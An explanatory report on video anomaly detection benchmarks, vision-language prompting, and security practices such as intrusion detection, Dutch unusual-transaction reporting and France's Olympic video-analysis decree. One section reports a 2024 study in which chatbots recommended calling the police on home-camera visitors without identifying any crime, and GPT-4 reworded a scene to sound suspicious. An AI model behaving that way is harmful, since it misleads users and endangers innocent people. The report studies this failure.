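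*AnyAnomaly* (Ahn, Jo and colleagues, 2025) uses a general vision–language model, with no additional training, to judge whether video frames show the event described in the user's text. To help the model, the software emphasizes important parts of each frame and arranges successive moments in a grid to show how an action develops.

### Does the detector use the definition?

Both groups tested their detectors by changing which anomalies count as targets. Liu, Wu and colleagues' test, Drift@5, uses five definitions, each of which includes only some of a dataset's categories. Ahn and colleagues make one category the target at a time. In both tests, the detector should score target frames above normal footage and above anomalies that the current definition excludes.

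Song and Lee explain in *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* that a detector can do well on these tests without using the definition because of the mix of frames that the target has to score higher than. The table gives the percentage of those frames that are normal.

| Test | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | Zhu and colleagues' dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift@5 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| One category at a time | 93.0% | 80.2% | 78.6% |

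The main measure is AUC, here the chance that a random target frame scores higher than a random non-target one. Because AUC is an average over pairs of frames, Song and Lee can split it exactly into two parts:

AUC = ω × AUC(target against normal) + (1 − ω) × AUC(target against excluded anomalies)

Here ω is the share of non-target frames that are normal, which is 88.5% in Drift@5 on Zhu and colleagues' dataset. If a detector scores target frames above normal frames 90% of the time but only guesses between target and excluded anomalies, its AUC on that test is 0.885 × 90 + 0.115 × 50, or about 85.4%. LaGoVAD scored 85.2%.

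Song and Lee then evaluated a branch of LaGoVAD that computes an anomaly score before the model combines the text and video features. This branch never receives the definition, so it gives the same scores whatever the user types. Under Drift@5, its AUC was only 1.2 percentage points below the full model's on XD-Violence and 0.6 points below on Zhu and colleagues' dataset.

A separate test measured the second part of the formula by removing normal frames from the comparison. The detector then had to give higher scores to the anomalies named in the definition than to other anomalies.

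| Detector | UCF-Crime | XD-Violence | Zhu and colleagues' dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 49.9% | 55.4% | 49.4% |
| VadCLIP | 58.9% | 73.4% | 57.5% |
| DeCoS (Song and Lee's method) | 64.6% | 88.1% | 62.3% |

LaGoVAD did no better than guessing on two of the three datasets. VadCLIP, an older detector that matches frames with category names, did better on all three, although its Drift@5 score on UCF-Crime was slightly lower than LaGoVAD's.

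Another experiment kept the frames fixed and changed only the text. If a detector follows definitions, it should separate shootings from normal footage better when the definition is "shooting" than when it is "explosion". On each dataset, the matching definition changed LaGoVAD's AUC by an average of no more than 0.1 points. It raised the AUC of InternVL3, a general vision–language model, by 14.5 to 20.9 points.

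Song and Lee had to adapt LaGoVAD to these tests. The model gives one anomaly score for a whole list of categories, so they ran it separately for each category, paired with "normal". One possible objection is that its developers might not use it this way. But LaGoVAD's overall Drift@5 results remained high under this procedure, and a model that had learned to use the text should presumably respond to a list containing one anomaly.

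LaGoVAD detects the kinds of trouble defined by its training videos, largely regardless of what the user types into the text box. If a hospital typed "a visitor without a mask", it would probably get alerts about fights and accidents. A buyer might not notice this in a brief trial, because someone who types "fighting" and gets an alert about a fight would reasonably conclude that the software was searching for what they typed.

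### Making definitions compete

Song and Lee's remedy, Definition-Contrastive Scoring (DeCoS), scores each definition relative to the others:

1. For each moment of video, the software uses CLIP to measure how much better each definition matches the picture than a description of normal footage does.
2. It subtracts the average of these values across all the definitions.
3. It adds a correction from a small trained network, also adjusted to average zero.
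4. It multiplies the result by the score from LaGoVAD's definition-blind branch, which estimates whether anything is wrong at all.

Suppose a frame of an explosion matches "explosion" better than it matches the normal description by 0.36, "shooting" by 0.30 and "riot" by 0.24. All three values are high because the scene looks violent. Subtracting their average of 0.30 leaves 0.06, 0 and −0.06, so only "explosion" keeps a positive score. This subtraction prevents general signs of trouble from raising every definition's score together.

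When the definition named one kind of anomaly and the detector had to rank it above all the others, DeCoS had an AUC of 76.1% on UCF-Crime, 87.1% on XD-Violence and 78.3% on Zhu and colleagues' dataset. The best of the other methods, InternVL3, had 64.9%, 71.1% and 71.0%. DeCoS still worked when Song and Lee replaced the event names with descriptions, such as "a person firing a gun", although its scores fell by 1 to 7 points. DeCoS was also faster, taking 34 milliseconds on one typical video, while the general vision–language models took 9 to 36 seconds.

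Most of the videos used to test whether a detector can pick out one of two events are made by joining clips. Song and Lee found only 43 suitable real videos, all from XD-Violence. On the real videos, the matching definition improved DeCoS's AUC by 36.1 points and VadCLIP's by 19.2. The general vision–language models, which had done well on the joined clips, gained almost nothing or got worse. Forty-three videos are too few to explain why, but the difference is a reason not to assume that results from joined clips carry over to real surveillance footage.

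DeCoS also needs more than one definition to compare. If the user supplies only one, the software compares it with "normal", and the AUC for ranking the named anomaly above others drops to between 69% and 80%. Song and Lee caution that all their definitions come from existing datasets, so the results do not show that DeCoS can follow any definition a user might write.

The multiplication in step 4 may impose a more basic limit. LaGoVAD's definition-blind branch was trained on crimes, accidents and similar events, and would presumably score a visitor without a mask close to zero. Multiplying by that number keeps the final score close to zero, however well the picture matches the definition. DeCoS can therefore help a guard choose among kinds of trouble, but it may be unable to detect an ordinary-looking act that a particular site forbids. None of the three datasets tests this, because nearly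 all their anomalies would worry people anywhere.

### Definitions that people might actually write

A guard who asked for alerts about shootings probably wouldn't mind one about an explosion. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *ESOM*, where they criticize their own group's earlier test, Drift@5, because some of its definitions require the detector to treat explosions or traffic accidents as normal, which few users would want. They argue that the acts that change between normal and anomalous in practice are mostly minor violations, such as smoking or jaywalking.

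The new benchmark, OpenDef-Bench, has 770 videos from surveillance datasets and new recordings. Annotators marked every event that might count as abnormal under some definition, then wrote definitions to suit the scene. A video of a pet entering a meeting room, for example, comes with definitions that make this an anomaly and others that don't. If the event counts as an anomaly, the definition lists 3 to 20 categories and exactly one matches; otherwise, none match. Some categories differ only in detail, such as "riding a bicycle with one hand" and "cycling with a passenger". The videos and definitions combine into 1,492 test samples.

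The benchmark asks detectors to find when the anomaly happens and to choose the right category.

| Detector | XD-Violence, Drift@5 (AUC) | OpenDef-Bench, timing (AUC) | OpenDef-Bench, category (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaGoVAD | 85.7% | 48.2% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision–language model | 81.7% | 52.7% | 27.4% |
| ESOM | 89.3% | 59.2% | 32.7% |

All three detectors score well on the older test and poorly on the new one. ESOM, the best of them, chooses the wrong category about two-thirds of the time.

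Changing definitions may not be the only reason for the drop. LaGoVAD's AUC was 45.7% on ShanghaiTech's campus videos, where the definition is fixed, so it seems to perform poorly on ordinary surveillance footage in general. ESOM reached 77.1% on the same videos, so its 59.2% on OpenDef-Bench is better evidence that changing definitions are hard for models to handle, although the two tests use different videos.

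The accuracy figures are also weak evidence of whether detectors avoid false alerts. HolmesVAU, another detector in the comparison, classified most videos as normal and had an accuracy of 0.71%, so few of the scored samples can have had "normal" as the correct answer. A hospital that drops its mask rule needs the detector to stop flagging missing masks, which is a different task from choosing the right category.

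Before any video arrives, ESOM uses a language model to turn the user's text into a table of what each category includes, what it excludes, and when such an event begins and ends. The table replaces category names with neutral labels such as letters, because a vision–language model already associates a word like "abuse" with certain scenes that may differ from what the user meant. On UCF-Crime, putting the names back lowered ESOM's AUC from 86.2% to 83.3%. On OpenDef-Bench, adding the table to plain Qwen3-VL-8B raised category accuracy from 27.4% to 31.9% but left the AUC for timing almost unchanged. Clearer wording seems to help the model name an act more than detect when it happens.

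### Instructions written for the test

Developers who rely on general models must make the same choice of wording when they run a benchmark. *QVAD* (Bekit, Karim and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision–language model to describe each stretch of video and a language model to score the description. If the language model's confidence is too low, it generates up to two follow-up questions about the footage. In one UCF-Crime video, the first description includes a person beside an open car door with a long, thin object. After a follow-up question about whether the object is going into the car, the language model changes its classification from normal to anomalous.

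The follow-up questions stay general, but Bekit and colleagues rewrite the scoring instructions for every dataset, because each one defines anomalies differently:

- For **UCF-Crime**, the instructions list crimes and hazards and tell the model to be conservative.
- For **XD-Violence**, they list six kinds of violence and classify arguments without physical contact as normal.
- For **ComplexVAD**, a dataset filmed in a single scene, they tell the model to ignore intent and legality and look for abnormal interactions, such as someone leaving an object and walking away.
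- For **UBnormal**, they add lingering near an entrance and repeated pacing.

This is reasonable, since a model can't infer what a dataset's creators had in mind. But QVAD's results show how well the system works after an expert has studied the definition and written roughly a page of instructions. A shop manager who types one sentence may get worse results.

The UBnormal instructions do not closely match the dataset. They class jogging as normal, while UBnormal's test footage includes running as an anomaly, and they do not mention jumping or seizures. QVAD still had an AUC of 79.6%, the highest in Bekit and colleagues' comparison. As with LaGoVAD, a good overall score is weak evidence that a detector applied the right definition.

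### When the prompt only says "suspicious"

Many users will not write a careful definition. If they only ask whether a clip is suspicious or anomalous, the model has to interpret the word based on its training.

Song and Lee tested a prompt of this kind in *A VLM Answer Is Not an Anomaly Score*. They asked four open vision-language models whether each clip was "anomalous, suspicious, violent, criminal, or dangerous", with "Yes" or "No" as the only allowed answers. They compared two ways of turning the same output into a score. One used only the chosen word, so every clip scored either 1 or 0. The other used the probability the model assigned to "Yes".

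On UCF-Crime, the average AUC was 72.2% with the word alone and 85.3% with the probability. Song and Lee repeated the comparison with other answer scales and on other datasets, including images of defective products, and the probability-based score was better in all 112 comparisons. Nearly all the difference arose because clips with the same answer were tied when scored by the word alone.

Asking the model for a number instead of a word helps, but not enough. On a scale from 0.0 to 9.0, which allows 91 answers, the models gave only about 13 or 14 different scores across nearly 70,000 video segments. If the probabilities are not available, a developer can ask the same question many times with random sampling and use the share of "Yes" answers as the score. Song and Lee found that this share gradually approaches the probability-based score, though they simulated the method with open models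 and did not test commercial services.

The results for individual crimes suggest how the models interpret the five adjectives. Each row compares one kind of crime with normal footage and gives the average over the four models.

| Kind of event | AUC, answer only | AUC, probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Assault | 89.6% | 99.3% |
| Fighting | 88.0% | 98.5% |
| Robbery | 78.4% | 96.3% |
| Burglary | 67.1% | 89.2% |
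| Shoplifting | 56.2% | 83.3% |
| Arson | 67.9% | 72.9% |

The models separated open violence from normal footage almost perfectly, so a vague prompt may be good enough for assaults and fights. With the answer alone, they did little better than guessing on shoplifting. Unreliable labels may explain some of the errors, since other annotators saw nothing wrong in many of the theft videos.

The prompt mixes rarity and threat, and nearly all the anomalies in UCF-Crime are harmful, so these tests cannot show which definition the models use. A fairer test would include clips of unusual but harmless behavior, such as the man walking backwards, to see whether the scores rise for those too.

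### Is it a crime, and should someone call the police?

An earlier study, *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (Jain, Calacci and Wilson, 2024), shows how much a model's judgment can change with the question. It used 928 videos from Amazon's Ring home cameras that residents of the Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York areas had shared in 2019 on Neighbors, Ring's social network. Each video lasts less than a minute and shows one person. Annotators classified 365 of them (39%) as theft or an attempted or actual break-in. In the other 563, someone waits at the door, leaves, or talks to a resident.

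The researchers gave GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet up to ten frames from each video. They told the models that the frames showed an unfamiliar person near someone's home, then asked either whether a crime was happening or whether someone should call the police. They asked each question three times per video, which gave 2,784 responses from each model to each question.

| Response | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.0 | Claude 3 Sonnet |
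|---|---|---|---|
| Crime: yes | 0.4% | 0% | 12.1% |
| Crime: no | 71.6% | 9.6% | 57.7% |
| Crime: ambiguous or refused | 28.1% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Police: yes | 3.9% | 46.1% | 44.4% |
| Police: no | 15.4% | 40.6% | 11.4% |
| Police: ambiguous or refused | 80.7% | 13.3% | 44.2% |

More than a third of the videos showed a crime. Gemini never identified one, but it recommended calling the police almost half the time. Claude recommended calling the police 1,237 times and identified a crime only 337 times, so it made at least 900 of those recommendations without identifying a crime. GPT-4 refused to answer most of the police questions, so its low rate of recommending a call is hard to interpret.

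In one video, annotators saw a visitor waiting for someone to answer the door. When asked about a crime, GPT-4 described a person standing near the door and reading some papers. When asked about the police, it described someone lingering suspiciously and looking through what seemed to be another person's mail, and it recommended calling them. The second question apparently changed GPT-4's description of the scene as well as its recommendation.

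Some difference between the two answers is reasonable. A resident might call the police about someone trying door handles, even before any theft, but not about a stolen newspaper. The word "unfamiliar" in both prompts could also have made ordinary visitors seem more threatening. But Jain and colleagues found that the models also gave different recommendations for videos of similar activities, including harmless ones, and neither explanation accounts for this.

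The researchers expected that a person's skin tone might affect the recommendations, but found no such influence. The recommendations were instead associated with the racial makeup of the neighborhood, although the prompts did not mention where the camera was. The models may have responded to visible features such as houses and gardens. Together, the activity and the other characteristics the researchers recorded explained only 10% to 37% of the variation in the models' decisions, so a resident could not easily have predicted when a model would recommend a call.

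All three models date from early 2024 or before, and their developers have since replaced them several times, so these percentages should not be applied to current systems. The method is still useful, because anyone who plans to use a newer model for home security can ask it both questions about the same clips, including many of ordinary visitors, and count how often it recommends calling the police without identifying a crime.

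## How has security practice dealt with the gap?

People who have to act on alerts have worked without an agreed definition of an anomaly. Network administrators have mostly searched for known attacks. Dutch banks report unusual payments to a government office, which decides which ones are suspicious. France listed the events to detect in a decree. Some researchers have trained software on the judgments of the people who review its output. Each approach can spare someone the work of investigating harmless oddities, but each has drawbacks.

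### Attacks as abnormal use

In *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), the computer scientist Dorothy Denning assumed that exploiting a computer's weaknesses requires using it abnormally, so "security violations could be detected from abnormal patterns of system usage". She proposed software that would build statistical profiles from the computer's activity records and flag departures from them. For example, it would flag an accountant's login that normally opens spreadsheets during office hours but starts copying password files at 3 a.m.

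Denning assumed only that attacks are abnormal. *Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* (Gates and Taylor, 2006) observes that many later researchers also assumed the reverse, that abnormal activity is an attack. But even if every attack looks abnormal, most alerts can be false when attacks are rare, as in the earlier example of the shop with few thieves.

Denning left open whether software could tell anomalies caused by intrusions from other anomalies, and whether it would find most intrusions. Gates and Taylor complained 19 years later that researchers had not tried to answer either question. Researchers had instead carried her assumptions over from single computers to whole networks, and added others. Gates and Taylor list nine assumptions in all.

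| Assumption | Objection |
|---|---|
| Attacks are anomalous | Attackers can make an attack resemble ordinary traffic |
| Attacks are rare | Attackers probe networks constantly |
| Anomalous activity is malicious | Faults and surges of visitors look anomalous too |
| Attack-free training data is available | Live traffic is full of probes and worms |
| Simulated data is representative | The standard simulated dataset was old and had too little variety |
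| Network traffic is static | Traffic differs between sites and keeps changing |
| False-alarm rates above 1% are acceptable | Even 1% can mean thousands of alerts a day |
| Everyone means the same thing by "malicious" | A military site may ban file-sharing that a university allows |
| Administrators can interpret anomalies | Most have too little time to investigate them |

The first three matter most for the choice between rarity and threat. Gates and Taylor challenge the idea that attacks are anomalous by citing researchers who found a detector's blind spots and then changed an attack to fit inside them. The researchers studied detectors on single computers but expected the technique to work on networks too. An attacker who does this moves q(x), the pattern of harmful events, toward f(x), the pattern of all events, until rarity gives no information about threat.

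Most of the evidence that attacks are common comes from scans, in which someone probes many addresses to find computers that respond. On one arbitrarily chosen day, 138 outside computers each scanned at least 25,000 addresses at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. They made about 8 million connection attempts, more than double the number of incoming connections that succeeded. Some detectors group similar connections and treat the smallest groups as attacks. On traffic like this, they would treat scans as normal and small groups of harmless connections as attacks, because scans form some of the largest groups.

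Gates and Taylor acknowledge that this counterexample works only if a scan counts as an attack. Scanning is like walking down a street and trying every car door. Most attempts presumably fail, and successful break-ins may still be rare. But an administrator who wants to find scans cannot do so by looking for rare events, and a detector trained on that day's traffic would treat scans as normal.

Plenty of anomalous traffic is also harmless. A 1990 study of a computer science department's network traced the anomalies to a flood of broadcast messages, a machine that kept transmitting, a new protocol and a graduate student's project. A 2005 study identified eight types of anomaly, and Gates and Taylor consider only four of them potentially malicious. The others included equipment outages, very large transfers between two computers, and "flash crowds", when many people visit a website at once.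 Harmless alerts could make up much more or less than half of the total, since some types are more frequent than others.

*Challenging the Anomaly Detection Paradigm* is a self-described "provocative discussion" and reports no new experiments. Its authors chose studies that bore on their argument, so it shows that the assumptions can fail but not how often. It also cites some results in favor of rarity. One detector, set to allow only ten false alarms a day, caught 40% of the attacks in a university's traffic, although the number of known attacks was small.

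Gates and Taylor mainly recommend that developers first decide which malicious activities they want to detect, then work out which features of those activities might look anomalous and search for those features. *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection* (Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues, 2022) describes a case that would suit this approach. Intruders who want an organization's secrets may infect only a few computers and stay hidden for a long time, but copying the data out may be easy to see in outgoing traffic. A developer who watches for large outgoing transfers is still looking for something unusual, but has a reason to think it is harmful. With this approach, however, the developer can't expect to find attacks that nobody has thought of.

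### The semantic gap

In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why organizations used so few anomaly detectors despite many years of research. The systems in use mostly compared activity with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks. They attributed the low adoption of anomaly detectors partly to a "semantic gap" between a report that something is unusual and an explanation that an operator can act on.

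An anomaly detector might flag an office computer for sending five times as much data as usual on Tuesday night. Someone may have stolen the customer database, or an employee may have backed up a folder of photographs. The analyst has to find out which, and the anomaly score doesn't help. By contrast, Rimmer and colleagues describe a signature in Snort, an open-source detector, that matches web requests containing the location of a particular system file on Linux computers. An analyst who gets that alert knows what the sender was trying to get and which computer to check.

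Sommer and Paxson also argued that mistakes are more serious in intrusion detection than in most other uses of machine learning. An online shop loses almost nothing by recommending the wrong book, but an analyst may spend an hour on a false alarm, and a single missed intrusion can do serious damage. They added that machine learning is better at recognizing things that resemble earlier examples than at finding something new, which makes it poorly suited to detecting unknown attacks. They advised developers to target a narrow, well-understood kind of attack.

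Signatures close the semantic gap because a person decides beforehand what each one means. But people can only write signatures for attacks already seen, so the first organizations to suffer a new attack get no warning, and others stay exposed until someone writes a signature and they install it.

Encryption has since made signatures less useful. Rimmer and colleagues explain that a detector usually cannot match the content of encrypted traffic against signatures unless the organization decrypts it in transit, which weakens the protection. Inspecting the content of all traffic is also slow on a busy network, and it invades privacy. Many detectors therefore use summaries of each connection, such as which computers communicated, for how long and how much data they sent. These summaries contain no text to compare with a signature, but they suit anomaly detection well. This gives defenders a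 technical reason to return to looking for rare behavior, whether or not rarity has become a better guide to threat.

Rimmer and colleagues call anomaly detection particularly promising because it can reveal new attacks, but they write that intrusion detectors still regularly raise false alarms after 40 years of work. The mixed results for newer detectors in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, described earlier, do not settle whether anomaly detection fulfills that promise. Even with an accurate ranking, the analyst still has to work out what happened, so the semantic gap remains in these systems.

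### Unusual first, suspicious second

Dutch law separates detecting unusual transactions from judging them suspicious. Banks, casinos, accountants, estate agents and other firms must report "unusual" transactions to the Financial Intelligence Unit, a government office housed within the national police. The unit analyzes the reports and declares a transaction "suspicious" if it finds enough reason to investigate, or a clear link to money laundering, an underlying crime or terrorist financing. It then passes the transaction to investigators.

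FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) gives the latest official counts. The percentages in the last row follow from them.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions reported as unusual | 2,334,167 | 3,484,373 | 3,055,362 |
| Transactions declared suspicious | 180,578 | 118,408 | 92,043 |
| Suspicious as a share of unusual | 7.7% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

In 2025, firms submitted 60% of the reports simply because a transaction met a fixed criterion, such as a credit card payment of more than €15,000. A firm that reports such a payment has followed the rule correctly even if the payment was legitimate, so the 2025 figures should not be read as a false-alarm rate of 97%. The unit says reports based on fixed criteria seldom give it a starting point but can add to an analysis already under way.

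Many of the transactions also have little to do with the Netherlands. If a German customer buys from an Italian online shop that uses a Dutch payment company, the Dutch company may have to report the payment. In 51% of the transactions reported in 2025, neither the sender nor the recipient had a direct link to the country. The unit shares such reports with its counterparts abroad, so a transaction it doesn't declare suspicious may still interest investigators elsewhere.

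The counts also depend on reporting habits. If a criminal takes €100,000 from a victim in 100 payments, one bank may report a single combined transaction and another may report 100. Credit card companies reported 10,771 transactions in 2023 and more than 420,000 in 2024, because their supervisor had told them to report every form of fraud, including past cases. This change alone would have lowered the ratio.

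Labeling a transaction "suspicious" doesn't mean that a crime took place, either. About half of the suspicious transactions in 2025 (47,047) came from matching reports with people whom investigators had already registered as suspects. These matches can reveal, for example, a bank account that detectives did not know about. But the second label therefore partly reflects whom the police were already investigating, as arrest records do. The unit's own investigations, including some prompted by requests from abroad, accounted for 37,545 suspicious transactions, or 1.2% of all transactions reported that year.

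The review allows a rough comparison between fixed criteria and human suspicion. Firms must also report any transaction they suspect is connected with crime. These reports made up 40% of the total, or about 1.2 million, and accounted for about 87% of the transactions declared suspicious, or roughly 80,000. That is a rate of about 6.6%, compared with about 0.65% for reports based on fixed criteria. The rates are approximate because the unit searches its database of past reports, so some transactions declared suspicious in 2025 may date from earlier years. Even so, the tenfold difference suggests that bank staff and their monitoring systems add information when they explain why a transaction looks suspicious.

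Under Dutch law, a firm that reports a suspicion is already applying the threat definition, and a fixed limit of €15,000 applies however many people spend that much, so "unusual" does not mean rare. The procedure separates the decision to report from the decision to investigate.

The second decision improves on the first mainly because the unit has information the bank lacks. In one case from the FIU-the Netherlands review, three banks reported several dozen transactions by two healthcare companies, partly because of large cash withdrawals. The unit found that one of the people involved had an extensive criminal record, that a liquidator had earlier established fraud, and that the companies reported very low labor costs. This combination was much harder to explain innocently than a large withdrawal alone. The Netherlands Labour Authority later arrested several people on suspicion of laundering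 more than €1 million.

A shop could copy this arrangement by sending a detector's alerts to someone with access to the till records and the staff list. That person could settle the case of the employee who carries off a T-shirt, which nobody could do from the video alone. On a street, the operator usually has no comparable records to check for a stranger without identifying people by their faces, which would make the surveillance far more intrusive.

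The procedure gives up privacy and speed. Firms send the government details of about three million transactions a year, and most of the people involved will never become suspects. The unit has funding for 128.5 full-time-equivalent staff, or one for roughly every 24,000 reports a year, so they cannot examine each report closely. Investigators can still follow a payment weeks later, but a guard has to recognize an assault while it is happening to stop it. The second step also misses any crime that looked ordinary to the bank and stayed below every limit, because nobody reported it.

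The difference in wording will soon disappear. Under new European rules that take effect in July 2027, firms will report "suspicious" transactions, while the unit's task stays the same, according to Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Aanbieding Jaaroverzicht 2025 Financial Intelligence Unit-Nederland* (2026), a letter from the Dutch justice minister to parliament. The English version of the annual review already uses "suspicious" for both stages in places, including in a sentence about the three million reports. Anyone comparing figures from before and after the change will need to check which decision "suspicious" refers to.

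### Eight events in a decree

A French law of May 19, 2023, passed for the 2024 Olympics, let organizers and police test automated video analysis at large sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings that faced a serious security risk. The software could search only for kinds of events the government had listed by decree, and a person had to decide how to respond to each alert. The software was not allowed to use facial recognition.

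A decree of August 28, 2023 listed eight kinds of event. The table sorts them by the definition each fits best, which is a judgment made for this report.

| What the definition relies on | Events |
|---|---|
| Harm, or a direct sign of coming harm | A fire breaking out; a person on the ground after a fall; too high a density of people |
| Breaking a rule | The presence or use of a weapon; a person or vehicle entering or staying in a forbidden or sensitive area |
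| Departure from routine | An abandoned object; a person or vehicle going against the usual direction of travel; a crowd movement |

Some of these could go in another row. Driving the wrong way down a one-way street breaks a rule and is dangerous, but a pedestrian walking against the crowd after a match may just have forgotten a coat. A sudden crowd movement may be people fleeing a gunman or running toward a singer. The law allowed such events on the list because they could indicate a terrorist attack or a serious threat to people's safety. Lawmakers thus based the list's purpose on the threat definition, but for at least three of the eight kinds, what the software would flag is usually harmless.

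The French list differs in emphasis from UCF-Crime's 13 kinds of event, though both were chosen with public safety in mind. It covers someone collapsing on a station platform, which UCF-Crime leaves out. It doesn't cover theft, and it covers a fistfight only if somebody falls, draws a weapon or sets off a crowd movement. These choices make sense for stadium crowds, but a shop that bought the same software would get no alerts about shoplifting.

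Unlike the detectors described so far, a published list lets residents read what the cameras are set to detect and object to it, and lets evaluators test each kind of event separately. The official committee that evaluated the French trial reported in early 2025 that performance varied considerably between kinds of event. Drivers whom the US Border Patrol flags for their routes can't read the criteria or object to them, because the agency keeps them secret.

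The decree lists which events count but leaves the thresholds to the people who set up the software. It does not specify how many people per square meter is "too high a density" or how long a bag must stand alone to be "abandoned." If the software waits only one minute, it will flag the bags of travelers who walk over to read a timetable. Waiting 20 minutes would reduce these false alarms, but a bomb might explode first.

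A closed list misses any harm that isn't on it. Adding one requires a new decree, so a new kind of attack could go unwatched for months. People planning harm can also read the list and might keep hold of their bags and walk with the crowd to avoid detection, although a fire or a person lying on the ground is harder to hide.

The authorization in the 2023 law ended on March 31, 2025, so any later use of the software requires another legal basis. Parliament tried to extend the trial in a bill on transport security, but in April 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down the extension because it had too little to do with the rest of the bill. The government then proposed reviving the trial in its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and in June 2025 the Senate approved a version that would allow the trial to run until the end of 2027.

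### Learning from verdicts

A list requires someone to decide in advance which events matter. Software could instead show people the anomalies it detects, have them mark which ones were worth seeing, and adjust its ranking to match.

Pelleg and Moore (2004), in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection*, took their main example from astronomy. In a survey of the sky, current theories explain about 99.9% of the objects. Nearly all the remaining records are strange for boring reasons, such as a faulty sensor, and only about 1% of them are worth an astronomer's time. Ranking by rarity would bury each useful anomaly among about 99 useless ones. Pelleg and Moore treated usefulness as something that only the user can judge, and built a procedure around a user with time to judge only a few records:

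1. The software fits a mixture model, which describes the data as a set of overlapping groups. It uses all the records, most of them unlabeled, and any labels the expert has already given.
2. For each group, it finds the records that belong to the group but fit it worst.
3. It takes turns among the groups to assemble a small batch of these records. Otherwise, a group with many badly fitting records could fill the whole batch.
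4. The expert assigns each record in the batch to a category, such as a known kind of star, a camera fault or something new.
5. The software refits the model with the new labels and starts again.

The labels help because useless anomalies often resemble one another. Once the expert has identified a few camera faults, the model can put camera faults in a separate group, and the rest no longer count as anomalies. Useful anomalies can form a small group in the same way. Pelleg and Moore report that their method could quickly find a few tens of useful records among hundreds of thousands.

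Das, Wong and colleagues (2016), in *Incorporating Expert Feedback into Active Anomaly Discovery*, kept an ordinary anomaly detector and changed only how it combines its evidence. The detector consists of many simple density estimates, each based on a different random combination of features. An event's score is a weighted sum,

s(x) = w₁z₁(x) + w₂z₂(x) + … + wₘzₘ(x)

where zᵢ(x) is high if the event has low density according to estimate i, and wᵢ is the weight of that estimate. The loop works as follows:

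1. All the weights start out equal, so the first ranking is by rarity alone.
2. The software shows the expert the highest-ranked event that the expert has not yet judged.
3. The expert labels it as an anomaly of interest or as normal.
4. The software adjusts the weights so that events labeled as anomalies tend to score above a cutoff near the top of the ranking and events labeled as normal tend to score below it. A penalty keeps the weights from moving too far from their starting values on the strength of a few labels.
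5. It ranks everything again and repeats the process until the expert's time runs out.

In a simplified street example, the software uses two density estimates, one for speed and one for time spent beside parked cars. A cyclist gets 6 for speed and 1 for time, and someone waiting beside the cars gets 1 and 5. With weights of 0.5 each, the cyclist scores 3.5 and the person waiting scores 3.0, so the guard sees the cyclist first. If the guard marks the cyclist as normal and the software changes the weights to 0.3 for speed and 0.7 for time, the cyclist scores 2.5 and the person waiting scores 3.8. The guard has then moved every fast but otherwise ordinary event down the ranking without writing a definition or labeling a training set.

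Das and colleagues measured how many true anomalies the expert saw within a fixed number of queries, which is close to what a guard with limited time cares about. Their method was consistently among the best they compared. But in both papers the "expert" was a set of labels that came with the data, so the answers were always available and correct, whereas a guard will sometimes misjudge a clip. If guards mark people as suspicious because of their age or clothing, as British control room operators did, the software will learn to do the same.

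Giving verdicts also takes time. In 2025, FIU-the Netherlands found that giving banks feedback on their fraud reports took more resources than expected. It spent more effort that year on feedback than on analyzing the reports, and put the analysis on its agenda for 2026.

The invented day described earlier shows how much feedback could help. Suppose the software follows a crude rule that comes from neither paper. It first shows kinds of event the guard has confirmed as harmful, then kinds the guard has not yet seen, starting with the rarest, and finally kinds the guard has only rejected. On the first day, the 500 alerts are for balloons, bags, dogs and cyclists, and the guard confirms one bag. On a second day just like the first, the software shows the 18 bags and then 482 people walking close behind strangers. The guard sees an average of about 10.6 of the 31 harms instead of one, as many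 as someone who had known the true rates from the beginning.

But the guard can give feedback only on what the software has shown. The cyclists went to the bottom of the ranking after one harmless day, so the guard would get no alert about the phone-snatching cyclist imagined earlier, whom ranking by rarity would have caught. The same could happen to bags. If each bag has a 1 in 18 chance of being harmful, there is a 36% chance that all 18 bags on the first day are harmless, and the guard would then stop getting alerts about bags. The penalty in Das and colleagues' method makes this less likely, because it limits how far a few verdicts can move the weights.

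The guard must also recognize the harm in the clip. If the thefts are too quick to see, the guard will reject all 482 clips of people walking close behind strangers. The next day's alerts will then be for ordinary walkers, the only kind the guard has not yet judged.

A security manager could guard against these failures by reserving some alerts for randomly chosen clips. The verdicts on those clips would also give an unbiased estimate of how often visible harm occurs, which the other alerts can't provide. On the invented street, however, a guard who checked 50 random clips a day out of 100,000 events, 31 of them harmful, would find a harmful one only about once every 65 days.
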